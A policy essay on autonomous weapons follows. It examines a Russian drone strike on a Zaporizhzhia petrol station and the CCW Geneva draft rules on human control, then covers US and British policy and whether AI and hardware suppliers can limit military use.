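The code is the most important evidence, because a drone that only navigates would not need a list of things to attack. But the public has only the Ukrainian investigators' description of it, and Russia has not confirmed their account. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. The point of impact also cannot show whether that drone selected a target, because it hit a wall on the way.

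There is therefore good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, and fairly good evidence that its software could select a target. It is a reasonable guess that the software had selected the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her claim does not cover attacks on soldiers or other countries' weapons.

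People still made the most important choice, to attack a petrol station. A petrol station is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action, and the reports mention no military use of this one. The software then left no chance to reconsider. A pilot with working video might have avoided the building or noticed the people below. But a piloted drone whose link is jammed can also crash into a residential street, so this accident alone does not show whether autonomous or piloted drones are more dangerous.

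Self-targeting drones may find and hit an object more precisely than a remote pilot can, as their supporters argue, but this helps civilians only if the object is a lawful target and nobody is standing next to it. Autonomy also creates a new common-cause failure, because drones with the same software are likely to misread the same scene in the same way, whereas pilots may make different mistakes.

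Zaporizhzhia's defenders now try to exploit such errors. Tom's Hardware reports that they have placed plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition and have put up about 240 miles (390 km) of anti-drone netting. The sheeting may save the tanks, but a drone that fails to find them could select another target on its list.

### The Geneva text

Governments negotiate rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on "elements" that a future agreement could contain. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), shows how the provisions work, although the group kept revising them until September 2026.

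The draft applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It applies even if an operator has set the target's parameters, for example by instructing a drone to look for propane tanks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair added this clarification because some delegations feared that the word "identify" would narrow the definition.

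The draft's central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A person must assess the legal obligations, and the weapon must operate under a responsible chain of command, but nobody has to approve each target. The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The draft gives no figures for these limits.

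States can provide for deactivation either by ensuring that people can switch the weapon off in time or by fitting it with a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism. The second option suits a drone without a radio link, but like the timer on a mine, the mechanism cannot respond to a child approaching the target.

The draft contains no rule on updating data. It would require states to reduce bias in data sets and to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, but a state could meet both requirements with a drone that carries a ten-year-old map. The general duty to take precautions would still apply. After Minab, it is surprising that the draft does not require a record of when somebody last checked the maps and target files, since keeping one would take little effort.

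The table applies the December draft to the Zaporizhzhia drone, assuming that the Ukrainian account is correct.

| Provision | Would the drone have complied? |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Unclear: people chose the station but could not stop the attack |
| Limits on target type, duration, area and number of attacks | Probably, since it had one destination, limited fuel, one warhead and a list of objects |
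| Use only against military objects | No, unless the tanks had become a military objective |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Only if it carried such a mechanism |
| No significant change to its own mission | Probably |
| Up-to-date maps and target data | No such rule |

The only clear breach is of the restriction to military objects, which was removed from the July 2026 draft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticises the removal. The draft states several prohibitions outright, including one on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, but it introduces the practical measures for human control with "should". That wording would make the measures hard to enforce, even in a binding treaty.

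Other parts of the draft became stronger. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the December draft had lost a clause requiring the weapons' effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the ICRC, the July draft contains a similar requirement and also calls for tests in realistic and changing conditions. Such tests might show that a drone trained to recognise tanks does not reliably avoid hitting the buildings around them.

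Human control remained the most contested point. In March the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Control requires that a person can affect what the weapon does. Good faith describes only what the person believes, so a commander who sincerely trusts a false record still acts in good faith.

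### What governments agreed in September and November

The experts finished their work at a session that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had scheduled for 31 August to 4 September. They adopted their report by consensus, meaning that no participating state objected (UN transcript, 2026). They agreed on a complete set of elements, including the definition. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128.

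The consensus covered the content but not its legal form, since the group had agreed to work on the elements "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument. Delegations were still adjusting the wording during the final session. According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier phrase "human judgment and control" but would accept "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", but Greece was satisfied that the rest of the text made clear that it still did.

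The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding agreement was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

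After more than ten years of discussion, governments now have a common text and a deadline. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the new mandate could end in 2028 with a non-binding document. By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026), and in October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. However, the body conducting the talks decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

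### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient, according to ThePrint. The petrol station strike offers some support for their view. The ban on attacking civilian objects and the duty to take precautions already apply to whoever launched the drone, regardless of its software. If Russian commanders ignored those rules when they chose the station, they would probably also ignore a new rule about software, and law-abiding states would give up weapons that their enemies keep.

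New limits could also stop armed forces from using autonomy to protect civilians. After an operator selects an incoming Shahed drone and orders an attack, Ukraine's latest interceptor drones can carry out much of the attack by themselves, Outlook India reports. During a raid by hundreds of Shaheds, operators may not have time to order each attack. An interceptor that chose its own targets in closed airspace might save many lives, but a treaty requiring human approval for every attack would prohibit it.

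Verification would also be difficult. The same cheap camera and computer can guide a drone to a target chosen by its pilot or let the drone choose its own, and a software update can convert one kind of drone into the other. Inspectors would need access to the code, which no army wants to share.

The case for binding limits is that general rules are weak. Most existing duties depend on what was feasible or what a commander expected, and courts can usually judge that only afterwards, with evidence the attacker controls. Engineers and lawyers can check a weapon against a specific rule before it is used. Jamming makes such a rule more necessary because it gives each army a reason to remove the human veto before its enemy does, and no army will want to restore it alone.

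The ICRC wants two additions to the Geneva text, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, because they might fail to recognise a civilian, a wounded soldier or someone trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

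The other would restrict the weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and lose that status when they get off. A tank normally remains a military objective wherever it goes, so a target list containing only tanks goes out of date much more slowly.

The second addition, a restriction to military objectives by nature, would do more for civilians in cases like Zaporizhzhia, where a drone aimed at propane tanks killed three people. It would have covered that strike, which a ban on targeting people would not. Reviewers can also compare the weapon's target list with the rule, without arguing over how much human judgement is enough. The restriction would still need an area limit, since a battle tank may be parked beside a school. Armies could no longer use autonomous weapons against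 some lawful targets, such as a house used as a headquarters, but could still attack them with weapons that people direct.

A compromise would be to set different limits for different surroundings. Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, accepts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but opposes them in ground combat among civilians, where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He describes a human error of his own from Afghanistan in 2009, when he authorised fire on the wrong position because his snipers, machine-gun team and radio intercepts all pointed to an enemy there. Two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a person should still have made the decision.

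### US policy after the January 2026 memo

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo that prioritizes rapid adoption of military AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, which the department last revised in 2023.

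A strategy memo that does not repeat a rule has not necessarily cancelled it. A Pentagon directive normally stays in force until the department cancels or replaces it, and in October Outlook India still described Directive 3000.09 as the US framework, including its requirement for human judgement and its review process. The directive therefore seems to remain in force, and the memo is better understood as a change of priorities. That change could still weaken the safeguard, because officials under orders to move fast may accept less human involvement even if the directive stays the same.

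Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees when it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither act writes the human-judgement requirement into law, and it is unclear whether Congress has gone further since the memo. Unless it has, the department can weaken the requirement on its own authority, much as it cut the civilian-harm staff in 2025.

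### Can a supplier set limits?

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February 2026, the day before the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon soon signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products, according to Human Rights Watch.

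The Pentagon reasonably objects to such limits because elected governments are supposed to decide which lawful weapons their forces use, and a commander cannot depend on software that a company might withdraw during an operation. But the supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, so its refusal can also be a useful warning.

In practice, a supplier's limits on use bind a military user only while the user has no good alternative. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access, but it first has to learn of a breach, which is difficult when the work is secret. Hardware makers have even less control. Ukrainian investigators have linked Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules to four families of Russian weapons. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the modules are neither designed for military purposes nor available in Russia, and that it cannot track them after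 sale.

### British policy

Since 2022 Britain has opposed autonomous weapons that lack "context-appropriate human involvement", and its government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. This wording is close to that of the US directive and the Geneva draft, and none of the three specifies which decisions a person must make or how much time and information that person needs.

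Britain is also building a "digital targeting web" to connect its sensors and weapons. Its 2025 defence review promised the network for 2027. If the network only recommends targets, a policy on autonomous weapons will not apply to much of what it does. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under the British plans, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, it would be hard to tell whether human involvement is preventing mistakes.
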